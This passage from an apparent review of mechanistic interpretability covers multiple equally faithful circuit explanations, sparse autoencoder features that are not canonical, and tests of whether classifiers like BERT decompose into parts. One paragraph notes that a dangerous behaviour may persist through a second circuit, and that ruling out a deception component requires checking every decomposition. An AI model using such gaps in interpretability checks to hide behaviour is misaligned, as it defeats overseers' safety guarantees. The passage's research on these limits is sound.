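Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough to examine every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

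They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carried out their steps. A network could, for example, compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". To test a match, they replaced neurons' activations with values from another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and required the network's output to match the algorithm's every time. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to groups of neurons.

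Many of these explanations may differ only trivially. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable with no effect on the output produces a new circuit that is just as faithful. But such additions don't explain how two different algorithms could both pass. Apart from the noise that the researchers added, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little evidence to distinguish between explanations.

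It is unclear how these results apply to large networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger and does far more tasks, so its size would raise the number while its range of tasks would lower it.

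Several researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) for the circuits that copy a token from earlier in a text. They used common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others, and found 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, even between searches that used tokens of the same frequency. But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. The researchers also built small transformers that used different components for two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that the search finds one of many equivalent circuits for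 the same mechanism.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable, so the result may not hold for every task or search method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found that two ablation methods, setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs, led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

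*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can all reproduce the same behaviour. Suppose one connection adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and two others add 3 and 2. The first connection alone adds as much as the other two together. Large networks have so many possible groups of connections that some are bound to have nearly equal totals. Small differences between these totals don't change the prediction if the right answer leads by a wide enough margin.

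The parts researchers find also depend on the tool they use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that don't divide further. They trained sparse autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, then added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some of these features helped the smaller autoencoders reconstruct the activations more accurately, so the smaller autoencoders had missed information. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated something the smaller autoencoders already represented.

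Many of the larger autoencoders' features were combinations, so these autoencoders didn't simply complete the list. A feature for Einstein, for example, divided into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Sparsity encourages such combinations because one combined feature can replace several active ones, as in the example of the network that draws animals. The features also depend on the training text. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on chats had one.

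Leask and colleagues aren't sure whether canonical units exist. Their results show that making sparse autoencoders larger probably won't find them, but a different method might. VPD's pieces aren't unique either, since they varied between training runs.

### One true decomposition or a useful one

The argument in numbered premises doesn't require a unique decomposition. A set of parts that allows local reasoning still does so when another set works equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare such alternatives to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Finding many decompositions that fit a network therefore isn't evidence that it has no separable parts, though it does weaken the inference from "these parts fit the network" to "the network computes with these parts".

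Méloux and colleagues say that someone with a practical aim could accept several explanations, as long as each allows accurate predictions or control. But explanations that fit every test so far may lead to different conclusions about something else. If two circuits can each produce a dangerous behaviour, a researcher who knows about only one might disable it and wrongly expect the behaviour to stop. Someone who claims that a network has no part for deceiving people also needs to know whether another equally good decomposition contains one, because a guarantee has to hold whichever decomposition researchers choose.

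In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to cover all the network's states and to justify leaving out any component by showing what effect it has. These standards resemble the strict requirement that VPD tries to meet.

### Testing whether a network decomposes

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, treat the existence of parts as something to test. They study classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and try to extract a smaller network for each category. To classify an input, they run all the smaller networks and choose the category with the highest score. The original network passes if the smaller ones meet three conditions:

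1. They rarely disagree with the original on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change could alter the answer. In practice, these are the 20% of inputs on which the original's top two scores are closest.
2. No two of them share too many units, measured as the units in both divided by the units in either.
3. Each is clearly smaller than the original.

Without the second condition, copies of the whole network would pass. One pruning method produced smaller networks that disagreed with the original on only 1% of the uncertain inputs, but these smaller networks overlapped by as much as 99%.

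Lee and colleagues tested a small version of the language model BERT on DBPedia-14, which has 14 categories of encyclopedia text, and AG News, which has four categories of news.

| | Required | DBPedia-14 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on uncertain inputs | At most 10% | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| Largest overlap between two parts | At most 50% | 36.3% | 39.5% |
| Units removed from each part | At least 30% | 50% | 50% |

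BERT passed on DBPedia-14 but failed on AG News. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT, also failed, because their parts disagreed with the original model too often unless the parts overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models largely decompose while vision models may face intrinsic barriers. That conclusion is too strong given one success in two language tasks, especially since the tasks differ in much more than their number of categories. The failures show only that the methods Lee and colleagues tried found no suitable parts.

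Even the network that passed offers limited support for studying parts separately. For one of the 14 categories, the smaller network disagreed with the original on about half of the uncertain inputs. The whole network still passed because the other smaller networks' scores compensated for these errors. Someone who studied that part alone would therefore have a poor understanding of how the original handles the category.

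Conversely, a network can fail this test and still have separable parts of another kind. An image classifier might use the same detectors for edges and textures in every category. Dividing it by category would then produce parts that overlap a lot, even if people could understand each detector separately.
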